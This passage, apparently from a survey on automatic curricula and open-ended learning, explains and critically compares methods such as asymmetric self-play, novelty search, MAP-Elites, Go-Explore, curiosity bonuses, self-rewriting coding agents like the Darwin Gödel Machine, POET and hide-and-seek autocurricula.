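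Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, in a small deterministic environment that can be reset, Bob takes the fastest route between any two states when this game is at equilibrium. If Alice earned a reward on some task, Bob would be slower than necessary there and could improve. If Bob were slow on a task that Alice never set, Alice could earn a reward by setting it and taking the fastest route. Neither situation can hold at equilibrium. The argument assumes that each policy is a complete table of states and actions and that starting states cover the whole environment. It does not carry over to neural networks trained by small updates.

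In the maze, Alice first set tasks involving no objects, then one, then two and three. A version of Alice that acted at random never used more than one. Self-play also helped an agent learn to build soldiers in the strategy game StarCraft, outperforming both ordinary training and training with a bonus for visiting rare states. However, the learning curves count only episodes on the final task, not self-play. In one experiment with a swimming worm, self-play made up 75% of the training steps, so it reduced total training by less than the curves suggest.

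Self-play can fail in the reverse version, where Bob must undo what Alice does. Alice may find something that is easy to do but very hard to undo and keep proposing it, so Alice's reward stays high while Bob makes no progress.

The other failure occurs when Bob beats Alice's time on every proposal, so Alice's reward is always zero and training can't improve Alice's policy. In the reverse version, this can happen because undoing a task is easier than doing it. For example, a car that has to rock its way out of a valley can coast back down, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat version for that task. It can also happen because Bob improves faster than Alice. Florensa and colleagues observed this in a maze, where Bob never learned to reach the goal from more than 40% of the starting points. The same group also analyzed the failure using an artificial Bob. Sukhbaatar and colleagues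 replied that this analysis relied on a sudden jump in Bob's ability, which they considered unlikely in practice, but their reply doesn't address the maze result, which came from ordinary training. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also reported that Alice mostly taught the swimming worm to move in one direction, and suggested training several different Alices.

Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, scaled up the repeat version at OpenAI, using a simulated robot arm and objects on a table. Alice moves the objects for a fixed number of steps, and Bob must then recreate the arrangement. Each episode has up to five goals. Alice gets 5 points if Bob fails and none if Bob succeeds. It also gains 1 point for a valid goal and loses 3 if an object ends up outside the permitted area. Bob gets 1 point for each object in place,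 loses that point if the object moves away, and gets 5 more for completing the arrangement.

These rewards no longer favour short tasks, so Alice may set goals far beyond Bob's ability. Whenever Bob fails, he can still learn by imitation, because the algorithm treats Alice's actions as a demonstration of how to reach the goal. Without this imitation, Bob failed every test task.

With imitation, Bob learned to push, flip, lift and stack blocks without training on the test tasks. Three hand-designed curricula that trained on those tasks did much worse, and even the most complete one never taught the robot to lift or stack. But these curricula had no Alice to supply demonstrations, and Bob also failed without demonstrations, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of Alice's choice of goals from that of imitation. In a larger experiment with up to ten objects, Bob could set a table and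 solve simple puzzles, but did not fully generalise to taller stacks of blocks. All of these experiments were in simulation, because Bob must start from exactly the same state as Alice.

### Choosing from the edge of past experience

An agent can also reuse states it has already reached as goals, without a proposer. These goals are usually achievable, but the most common ones are also the easiest. In the method described earlier for learning from imagined images, a robot facing a closed door collects mostly images of a closed door, so it mostly sets itself the goal of leaving the door closed.

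*Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this by giving more weight to rare states. It trains a generative model q on past states, weights each state s by q(s)^α, with α between −1 and 0, and trains the next model on the weighted sample. If the door is closed in 90% of the images, ajar in 9% and open in 1%, then with α = −1 each situation makes up a third of the new goals. With α = −0.5, the shares are 70%, 22% and 7%, a gentler correction that depends less on the model's estimates for rare states.

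Repeating this step leads to an even spread of goals over all valid states, provided the policy reaches states at least as varied as its goals and the model's estimates roughly track how often the agent visits each state. A real robot trained with Skew-Fit, using only camera images and no human-supplied goals, opened a door occasionally after three hours and eventually succeeded 95% of the time. Without the reweighting, the robot only began to open the door after five hours.

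An even spread still puts most goals in familiar territory. If an agent has explored a disc with a radius of 10 metres, the outermost metre contains only 19% of the area, so about four goals in five lie further inside. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, focus on the edge instead. Their algorithm, MEGA, draws 100 previously achieved goals, discards those that the critic rates as too hard, and picks the one in the most sparsely visited region. Once the agent gets there, it acts more randomly, which may take it somewhere new. (Go-Explore, an earlier algorithm, uses the same trick.)

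In a winding maze, MEGA reached the far corner after about 2,000 episodes. An agent that used the same learning algorithm but drew its goals evenly from past experience had not solved the maze after a million steps. The best earlier method needed about 7.5 million steps, almost 100 times as many as MEGA, but it used a different learning algorithm, so the choice of goals does not explain all of that difference. In a second maze, a teacher that chose goals of intermediate difficulty also succeeded, probably because that maze was a single corridor with only one edge to follow.

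The third method looks for goals on which the agent's own predictions conflict. Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, train several critics on different samples of the same experience and choose goals in proportion to the standard deviation of their predictions. To simplify, suppose three critics predict the agent's chance of success:

| Goal | Predictions | Standard deviation | Share of training |
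|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.008 | 3% |
| At the edge | 0.20, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.287 | 95% |
| Out of reach | 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.008 | 3% |

Measuring disagreement among critics takes no extra attempts. It should also avoid favoring goals decided by a coin toss, which mislead a learnability score, because with enough data every critic predicts 0.5 and the disagreement disappears.

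The method learned faster than the alternatives on most of the 16 robot and maze tasks, although random goals with hindsight relabelling were competitive on some. Zhang and colleagues also report that it clearly beat Goal GAN on two tasks with a four-legged robot. But random goals with their learning algorithm also beat Goal GAN on those tasks, so the result provides little evidence about how to choose goals.

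### When the edge grows in the wrong direction

All of these methods can lead an agent to pursue goals that aren't useful. Racanière and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car learning to do flips, which would be challenging and novel but not particularly useful. Pitis and colleagues saw something similar when they used MEGA to train a robot arm to stack blocks. After about 5 million steps, performance began to deteriorate because the agent was pursuing goals beyond the edge of the table. The number of distinct outcomes can keep rising in such cases, so the trainer has to track success on the intended tasks separately.

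The problem grows with the number of dimensions. If each dimension has 10 positions, there are 100 goals in two dimensions and a million in six. An agent that moves one position at a time needs only 18 moves to get from one corner to the opposite corner in two dimensions, and 54 in six. Exploring evenly in all directions therefore becomes impractical while the direct route is still short.

Pitis and colleagues' second algorithm, OMEGA, gradually switches to the intended goals. It picks one of them with probability

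1 / max(KL − 3, 1)

and otherwise follows MEGA. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the agent's past outcomes cover the intended goals. It is infinite if they do not overlap at all, which makes the probability zero. At a KL of 13 the probability is 10%, and at 4 or below it is 100%. This kept performance on block stacking stable, but it gives no direction until the agent has already begun to reach the intended goals.

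Racanière and colleagues instead added a fourth term to the setter's objective, which rewards goals that a separate network cannot distinguish from the intended ones. They tested it on pairs of 12 bright colours. An agent trained only on those pairs learned nothing. An agent with the ordinary setter learned them eventually, and one whose setter had the extra term learned them much sooner. In the grid world of combining objects, however, training directly on the intended tasks gave earlier progress, though training with the extra term later overtook it. This is a reason to check whether the agent can learn the target directly before building a curriculum toward it.

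*DISCOVER* (2025) uses direction from the start, by balancing three properties of each candidate goal. Achievability is whether the agent can get there, novelty is whether it would learn something by trying, and relevance is whether the goal brings it closer to the target task. In a maze, the candidates might compare like this:

| Candidate goal | Achievable | Novel | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
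| A spot next to the start | Yes | No | No |
| The end of a passage leading away from the target | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| The furthest point reached on the way to the target | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| The target itself | Not yet | Yes | Yes |

Only the third goal does reasonably well on achievability, relevance and novelty. The first is the most achievable, the last is the most relevant, and the second and third are similarly novel.

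The method relies on the critic's predictions and their uncertainty, which avoids the trap of straight-line distance described earlier. *DISCOVER* includes a proof that the method reaches its target efficiently in a linear bandit, a simplified setting where the payoff of each choice is a linear function of its known features. In simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, the method consistently beat earlier exploration methods. Experiments with mazes of different dimensions suggest that direction helps most when the goal space is large.

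DISCOVER's weak point is its estimate of how relevant a goal is to the target. Early in training the agent has never been near the target, so its critic has to generalise from places the agent knows, and it can overrate goals that don't lead to the target. A sign of this would be that the agent keeps reaching new goals but stops getting closer to the target. DISCOVER also only selects from existing candidate goals, so another process has to supply them.

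## Searching for novelty instead of progress towards an objective

Novelty search selects agents that behave differently from earlier agents, whether or not they come closer to the target. Unlike DISCOVER, it doesn't need to estimate which goals lead to the target.

### Deceptive objectives

An objective is deceptive if following it leads into a dead end. In a woven finger trap, for example, pulling your fingers apart tightens the trap, and you have to push them together first to get out. The agent at the wall, described earlier, had the same problem, because it had to move away from its target to reach the door.

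Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied deception in evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of policies instead of training a single one. The algorithm runs every policy, gives each a fitness score, and makes new policies by copying the high scorers with small random changes (mutations). Fitness can be deceptive. If it measures closeness to the exit of a maze, policies that end in a blind alley beside the exit get many copies, while those that head away from the exit get few, even if the only open route starts that way. Many remedies keep the population varied, but fitness still decides which variants survive, so a sufficiently misleading score can make them fail too.

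A designer can instead reward the right intermediate steps, as hand-designed curricula do. This requires knowing the steps in advance, which Lehman and Stanley argue may be impossible for ambitious problems.

### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, replaced fitness with a measure of novelty. A person first chooses a behaviour description, a list of numbers b(x) that summarises what policy x did. For a robot in a maze, it could be the coordinates of the place where the robot stopped. The policy's novelty is the mean distance from this description to its k nearest neighbours:

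ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ dist(b(x), μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest behaviour among those of the current population and an archive of past behaviours. One round goes as follows:

1. Run each policy and record its behaviour description.
2. Compute its novelty.
3. Add the behaviour to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
4. Copy the most novel policies, with mutations, to make the next population.
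5. Check whether any policy has solved the task. The objective matters only here, to decide when to stop.

Suppose the archive holds the points (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (5,5), k is 2, and novelty is measured only against the archive. A robot that stops at (1,1) is 1 unit from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1.0. A robot that stops at (6,6) is 1.41 units from (5,5) and 7.81 from the next nearest point, so its novelty is (1.41 + 7.81)/2, or about 4.6. If the exit were at (2,2), an objective-based algorithm would copy the first robot, while novelty search would copy the second.

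Novelty scores fall as nearby locations are added to the archive. A robot at (6,5) would score 4.0 now, but only 1.0 once (6,6) is in the archive. Without an archive, the population could return to places that earlier generations had left and receive high novelty scores for them again.

Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and used a population of 250. The threshold for entering the archive fell by 5% if 2,500 evaluations passed without an addition, and rose by 20% if more than four behaviours entered in that time. They evolved the policies with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small neural networks and adds nodes and connections by mutation, so simple behaviours tend to come first. Once the population has tried every simple way of crashing into the nearest walls, a policy has to avoid those walls to do anything new.

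### Mazes and a walking robot

The robot in their experiments had six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the exit. It had 400 time steps to reach the exit. They ran NEAT 40 times on each of two mazes with each of three rules for choosing which policies to copy, for up to 250,000 evaluations per run:

| Policies selected for | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved |
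|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of final position | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, selecting for the objective worked no better than selecting at random. Lehman and Stanley designed the maze to be deceptive, so the result shows that deception can make an objective fail, but not how often it does. The objective, straight-line distance to the goal, was also crude. Distance along the corridors would not have misled the search, but computing it requires a map.

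The 2011 paper compares several behaviour descriptions. When the robot's position was recorded 200 times per run, giving a description of 400 numbers, novelty search did about as well as before. Treating all positions within the same square of a four-by-four grid as identical slowed it about threefold, to 117,107 evaluations. But when the description was the robot's distance from the exit, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Two robots equally far from the exit then counted as identical, even if one was on the right route and the other was in a blind alley.

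They also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot that could sense only whether each foot touched the ground. Each attempt lasted 15 seconds or until the robot fell. Objective-based search rewarded the distance covered, while novelty search described the robot's behaviour by its position at each second. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for objective-based search. The best walker covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with objective-based search. Rewarding distance favours robots that fall a long way forward over robots that make a first clumsy attempt at stepping, and over 40% of the objective-based runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps. Novelty search found a rhythmic gait in 80% of its runs. However, it also used more information, since the objective depended only on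 the robot's final position.

### The argument from stepping stones

Lehman and Stanley conclude more generally that reaching an ambitious result depends on intermediate results, or stepping stones, that often look nothing like it. A search guided by an objective discards these stepping stones because it rewards resemblance to the final result. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the objective is, the less its score helps guide the search. A search that collects many different results is more likely to keep the ones that later prove useful. Lehman and Stanley expanded this argument into a book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015).

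Their best-known evidence outside robotics comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures. Visitors saw 15 images, picked the most appealing, and got a new set of mutated copies. They could also publish an image for others to continue from. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, recount that visitors evolved a picture of a skull in 74 generations. When researchers made that skull the objective of the same evolutionary algorithm, 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each failed to reproduce it.

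This comparison is less fair than it looks, because the algorithm had to produce one particular picture, while nobody had asked the visitors for a skull. If the mutations had gone differently, they would have published some other striking image. The experiment shows that an objective can be a poor guide to a known target, but it doesn't show that people without an objective would have produced the same image again.

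The visitors also judged what was interesting, which novelty search cannot do. Woolley and Stanley tested how much such judgement adds by letting a person pick promising robots in the deceptive mazes and start short bursts of novelty search or ordinary optimisation from them. This solved the mazes three to four times as fast as novelty search alone, and eight to ten times as fast by the clock, including the time the person spent deciding.

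### When the space of behaviours is too large

Novelty search does badly when there are too many ways to be new. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze to let robots wander into the empty space outside. Robots could then keep earning novelty by stopping at slightly different spots there, without learning to navigate. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs, and objective-based search did no better, solving it in 2.

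*Novelty Search* (Doncieux et al., 2019) argues that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like sampling uniformly at random from the behaviours the agent can produce. This is useful because an algorithm can't sample behaviours directly. It can only change a network's weights, and most random changes lead to a few common behaviours. But uniform sampling takes longer as the behaviour space grows. If the final positions in a maze fall into 50 × 50 cells, a uniform sampler needs 2,500 attempts on average to hit one particular cell. Each extra coordinate with 50 positions multiplies that number by 50, so large behaviour spaces pose the same problem as large goal spaces.

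A description with many numbers does not always create such a space. The 400-number description worked in the enclosed maze because a robot's successive positions lie close together and the walls limit where it can go. Computer programs have no such limits. *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (Jundt and Helmuth, 2019) used evolution to write short programs of the kind set in introductory courses. It described each program's behaviour by its outputs on 100 or more test inputs, so almost any change to a wrong answer counted as new. In 100 runs on each of nine problems, novelty search solved only two of the problems.

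The designer therefore puts much of the knowledge that would otherwise go into the objective into the behaviour description. *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that this makes the exploration, and the diversity it achieves, depend on the designer's beliefs. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a bad choice. If the description were the direction a maze robot faces at the end, the robot could produce every possible behaviour by spinning on the spot.

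In the same paper, Doncieux and colleagues also found that novelty search kept favouring policies whose mutated copies spread widely, even after the population had reached the limits of the space. Such policies are good starting points if the task later changes, a benefit that uniform sampling alone would not explain. To measure the spread, they took policies from different stages of the search, made 5,000 mutated copies of each, and counted how many of the maze's 2,500 cells the copies reached.

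### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search also does not reward improving a behaviour once it has been found. A policy that staggers to a spot and one that walks there directly get the same novelty score if the behaviour description records only where they end up. Quality diversity algorithms therefore search for many different behaviours and the best way of doing each.

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, is the simplest of them. The designer picks a few features of behaviour and divides their range into cells. The archive then stores one policy per cell, the best found so far:

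1. Pick a stored policy at random and mutate it.
2. Run the new policy, and record its features and its score.
3. Find the cell that matches its features.
4. Store the new policy if the cell is empty or if it beats the policy already there. Otherwise discard it.

Suppose the cells are places in a maze and policies score higher for using less energy. A policy that uses 9 units to reach a cell replaces one that used 12. A policy that uses 30 units to reach an empty cell also enters the archive, because no other policy has reached that cell, and it can then serve as a stepping stone. An older method, novelty search with local competition, needs no grid. It gives each policy a novelty score and a second score for how many of its nearest neighbours in behaviour it outperforms (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2018, *Quality Diversity Through Surprise*).

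Gravina and colleagues also point out that most earlier studies tested such methods on at most four hand-drawn mazes. They generated 60 deceptive mazes. The most reliable method on these combined local competition with novelty and "surprise", which measures how far a behaviour departs from a prediction based on recent generations. They suggest that surprise helps because it lets the search return to areas it has already visited.

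Some researchers doubt that a search needs an explicit measure of diversity. Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, split one objective into many. In a deceptive maze, where the objective was a robot's progress towards the exit, they divided the maze into up to 64 areas and counted progress within each as a separate objective. Their algorithm picks each parent by lexicase selection, which puts the objectives in random order, keeps only the policies that do best on the first, then the best of those on the next, and so on until one remains. Because the order is redrawn each time, a policy that excels in one area can become a parent even if its total progress is poor.

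With the same number of evaluations, this method reached the exit sooner than MAP-Elites, while the version with a single undivided objective never reached it. On another deceptive problem, moving a knight around a chessboard without visiting any square twice, the method with 16 or 64 objectives found longer tours than MAP-Elites. Boldi and colleagues did not compare it with novelty search. Dividing the maze into areas uses the robot's position, which MAP-Elites also uses for its grid. But splitting the objective by time, into successive parts of the episode, worked about as well in the deceptive maze and doesn't require that knowledge. Adding everything up into one number therefore seems to have caused much of the deception. On tasks that were not deceptive, MAP-Elites generally explored better.

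Jundt and Helmuth combined the two approaches by adding a novelty score for each test input to the list that lexicase selection shuffles. The combination made little difference on the programming problems in runs of 300 generations, but did significantly better than lexicase selection alone in runs of 1,000. Novelty therefore seems to help most after a search for performance has stalled.

### Go-Explore

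Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, applied the archive to video games in 2019. Their hardest test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must climb ladders, cross a room and jump over a skull to fetch a key before earning any points. The deep Q-network, which had mastered many other Atari games, scored zero.

Ecoffet and colleagues blamed two faults in earlier exploration methods. An agent can lose track of a promising area after its attention turns elsewhere, and an agent that acts randomly in order to explore often dies on the way back to the place it should explore from. Go-Explore separates returning from exploring:

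1. Shrink each screen image to a few coarse grey pixels, and treat images that then look alike as one cell.
2. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring those that the agent has seldom visited.
3. Return to it by loading a saved state of the game.
4. Take random actions from there.
5. Store any new cell, with the route to it. If the agent reached a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, replace the old route.

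The resulting routes are fixed sequences of button presses, which fail if the game varies at all. A second phase therefore trains a policy by starting it near the end of a good route and moving the starting point backwards, as in the corridor with twenty choices.

The trained policies averaged over 43,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, nearly four times the previous best. Defining the cells by the character's position, room and keys, instead of by coarse images, raised the average above 650,000. In *Pitfall*, where earlier algorithms had not scored above zero without human demonstrations, this version averaged almost 60,000. The fifteenfold gain on *Montezuma's Revenge* again shows how much the results depend on the behaviour description. A physical robot cannot load a saved state, so a later version trained a goal-conditioned policy to return to the chosen cell.

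### Curiosity bonuses and the noisy television

A single agent can also seek novelty through its reward. The trainer adds a bonus to the environment's reward at each step, and the bonus is larger in unfamiliar situations. The oldest method counts visits:

bonus = β / √N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit earns a bonus of 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. But in a game with a camera view, the agent almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so every count stays near one. Bellemare and colleagues (2016) instead estimated the count using a model of which images are common.

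Another kind of bonus rewards the agent for prediction error. The early curiosity design used this bonus, and Schmidhuber replaced it because random events kept the error high. In the standard example of this failure, the agent can earn the bonus indefinitely by standing in front of a television that shows random pictures. Burda and colleagues (2018) put such a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent then learned to reach the maze's actual reward far more slowly.

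In the same year, Burda and colleagues proposed random network distillation, which avoids predicting the future. One neural network gets random weights that never change. A second network trains to reproduce the first network's output for each image the agent sees, and the bonus is its error:

bonus = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The fixed network f always gives the same output for the same image, so the trained network f̂ can learn to predict that output for any image that comes up often enough, even if its timing is unpredictable. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with this bonus averaged about 8,000 points, above the average human score but well below Go-Explore's later result.

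The bonuses respond differently to noise:

| What the agent sees | Visit count | Prediction error | Random network distillation | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A corridor it knows well | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| A room it has just entered | High at first | High at first | High at first | High while predictions improve |
| A screen switching at random between 20 pictures | Falls | Stays high | Falls | Falls |
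| A screen of ever-changing static | Stays high | Stays high | May stay high | Falls |

Only learning progress, which Schmidhuber proposed as a replacement, also gives a low bonus for static. The unenclosed maze causes the same kind of failure, but with endless different places to stop instead of different pictures.

*BR-NS* (2021) combines the two lines of work by replacing the nearest-neighbour calculation in novelty search with a score modelled on random network distillation, so the search no longer needs an archive of past behaviours. Earlier attempts to drop the archive compared each policy only with the current population and explored less reliably.

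### Archives of agent programs

Recent systems keep archives of whole agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started from Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible to find in practice, so their system tests each change on programming problems instead. Its first agent was a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and one for editing files. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the code around it changes:

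1. Choose a parent from the archive. Its chance rises with its test score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
3. Test the new agent on 10 problems, and on more if it does well.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

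The first step spreads the search by favoring agents with fewer offspring. Suppose an agent's weight is its score divided by one plus its number of offspring. An agent that solves 50% of the problems and has nine offspring has a weight of 0.05. One that solves 30% and has no offspring has a weight of 0.3, so the system picks it six times as often. Go-Explore similarly favors rarely visited cells. The system is not novelty search in the strict sense because it does not measure how different two agents are. It also never abandons the objective.

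After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. Picking the best of many agents on a noisy test tends to overstate the winner's ability, but the same agent also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a benchmark not used in the selection, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. An algorithm that kept only improvements would have discarded two of the best agent's ancestors, which scored below their own parents.

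The researchers tested the archive by removing it, so that the system always modified its latest version that could still edit code. Without the archive, the system did worse on both benchmarks, because one bad change made every later improvement harder. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), which reviews the published tests, reports that 51.3% of the agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% without the archive. A chain that must accept every working change is a weak baseline, but the full system also outperformed a stronger one, a variant that chose its parents greedily.

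Getting better at programming helps an agent rewrite itself in a way that getting better at writing poetry would not. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore made the code that proposes changes part of the program the agent can edit. They tested this system, DGM-Hyperagents, on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and on writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median test scores over five runs of 100 rounds, with 95% confidence intervals.

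| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Without the archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| With the code that proposes changes fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

Removing the archive eliminated most of the gain, but the wide intervals show that some runs made progress without it. The first agent scored zero on paper review because it gave answers in the wrong format, which also makes the improvement look larger than it was. Without the archive, each new agent replaced its predecessor even if it was worse. The result is therefore good evidence against discarding old agents without checking whether the new ones are better, but weaker evidence that a search needs a large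 and varied archive.

The robot task also had a deceptive objective. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, then were tested on writing one that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. Standing tall is an easy partial solution, but jumping raises the body higher. Agents from the full system almost always wrote rewards that led to jumping, while those from the hand-adapted version often got only as far as standing.

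In both systems, people wrote the rule for choosing parents. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that when researchers let hyperagents rewrite this rule in early trials, the new rules beat random choice but not the hand-designed rule. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, instead scores stepping stones directly by what they lead to, guiding its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

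The tests stayed fixed, so these archives can hold only agents that are good at one set of problems or are steps toward such agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests evolving the problems together with the agents, as the earlier algorithm POET did with obstacle courses and walking robots.

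## Making environments and opponents grow harder with the agent

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* evolves training environments alongside the agents that learn in them. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested it on a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross a course of stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. The agent earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.

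### Obstacle courses that evolve

POET starts with one flat course and one untrained agent, and builds up a population of courses that each have their own agent. It trains the agents continually and carries out the other steps at intervals:

1. Pick courses whose agents score at least 200 and mutate them, for example by making the stumps a little taller.
2. Run a copy of the parent course's agent on each new course. Reject the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
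3. Add the most novel of the remaining courses to the population.
4. Train each agent on its own course. Wang and colleagues used an evolution strategy, which tries 512 slightly altered copies of a policy and moves its weights towards the copies that scored best.
5. Try every agent on every other course. If a visitor beats the resident agent, either at once or after one training step, a copy of the visitor takes over.
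6. When the population exceeds its limit, retire the oldest courses.

ACCEL also mutates levels, but it trains one agent to handle all of them. POET produces a collection of specialists.

The transfers in step 5 can help in either direction. In one run, an agent on flat ground learned to shuffle in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the improved agent back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, while the original crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training. About half of all replacement attempts succeeded. When Wang and colleagues switched transfers off, three further runs solved none of the courses in the most difficult class.

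They also tested whether simpler methods could solve the courses POET generated. Training directly on five of these courses, with five attempts at each, never produced a score above 40. The agents typically walked up to the first big obstacle and stopped, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. A second comparison used a direct-path curriculum, which started on flat ground and raised the obstacle settings step by step until they matched the target course. It often solved targets in the easiest of three difficulty classes but failed on the other two.

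This comparison favours POET in two ways. First, as with the Picbreeder skull, the researchers chose targets that the open-ended search had already found, and they acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. Second, the direct-path curriculum got only as many training steps as POET had spent on the target's direct line of ancestors, which leaves out the steps spent on the rest of the population that supplied the useful transfers. A full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

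### Enhanced POET

The original POET stopped producing new challenges after about 20,000 rounds because its few obstacle settings could produce only a limited variety of courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these settings with a small neural network that outputs the height of the ground at each point. Mutations can add nodes and connections to this network, so the terrain can become more complex without a fixed limit.

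The old novelty measure compared settings such as stump height, so it no longer applied. The new measure ranks all past and present agents by their scores on a course and compares this ranking with the rankings on other courses. Suppose five agents have the ranks −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5 on flat ground. If gentle bumps leave the order unchanged, the distance between the two courses is 0, however different they look. If high stumps reverse the order, the distance is √(1² + 0.5² + 0² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 1.58. The order can change because, for example, an agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground but can step over stumps. Before ranking, the measure clips very high and very low scores to fixed limits, so differences among agents that all fail badly do not count.

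This measure works without any knowledge of obstacle courses, but with it POET needed 82% more training steps to reach the same variety and difficulty on the original type of course. A stricter transfer test offset part of this increase by cutting training steps by about 20%. Under this test, an agent from another course must beat the best of the current agent's last five scores both before and after a training step.

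Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agents up to that point and that an agent later solved. The count kept rising throughout a run of 60,000 rounds, which took 12 days on 750 cores. They expect even this world to run out of new courses like these eventually, because the walker can physically cross only a limited number of ground shapes.

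A repeat of the test compared POET with a hand-designed curriculum that raised the terrain from flat to full height in 50 small steps. Agents trained on this curriculum solved some courses from early in the runs but did significantly worse than POET's agents on later ones.

### Opponents that keep changing the task

Opponents that learn can make a task harder while the environment stays the same, as in self-play at board games. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders get a reward of 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite reward. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers cannot move and neither team gets a reward, which gives the hiders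 time to prepare.

Agents get no reward for touching objects, but they learned to use them in a sequence of strategies and counter-strategies:

| Episodes of training | Team that adapts | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
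| About 110 million | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building |

The designers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps away. Agents could ride a box because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, so an agent that held on to the box beneath it took the box along.

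The sequence of strategies depended on the scale and variety of training. Runs that used fewer than 32,000 chunks of experience per update never reached the ramp defence, and fewer strategies appeared when the researchers randomised the environment less. Baker and colleagues think this game is unlikely to produce a seventh strategy.

Reward is a poor measure of progress in such a game because it stays the same if both teams improve equally. The hiders' reward even kept falling after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far agents moved objects and how many they locked, and tested the agents on five new tasks. The skills produced by the curriculum worked in hide-and-seek but were hard to reuse elsewhere. Agents with hide-and-seek training did slightly better than agents without it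 on three tasks that involved navigation, memory or placing boxes. They learned to build a shelter around an object slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch, although they had built shelters in the game.

### XLand: choosing from a vast set of games

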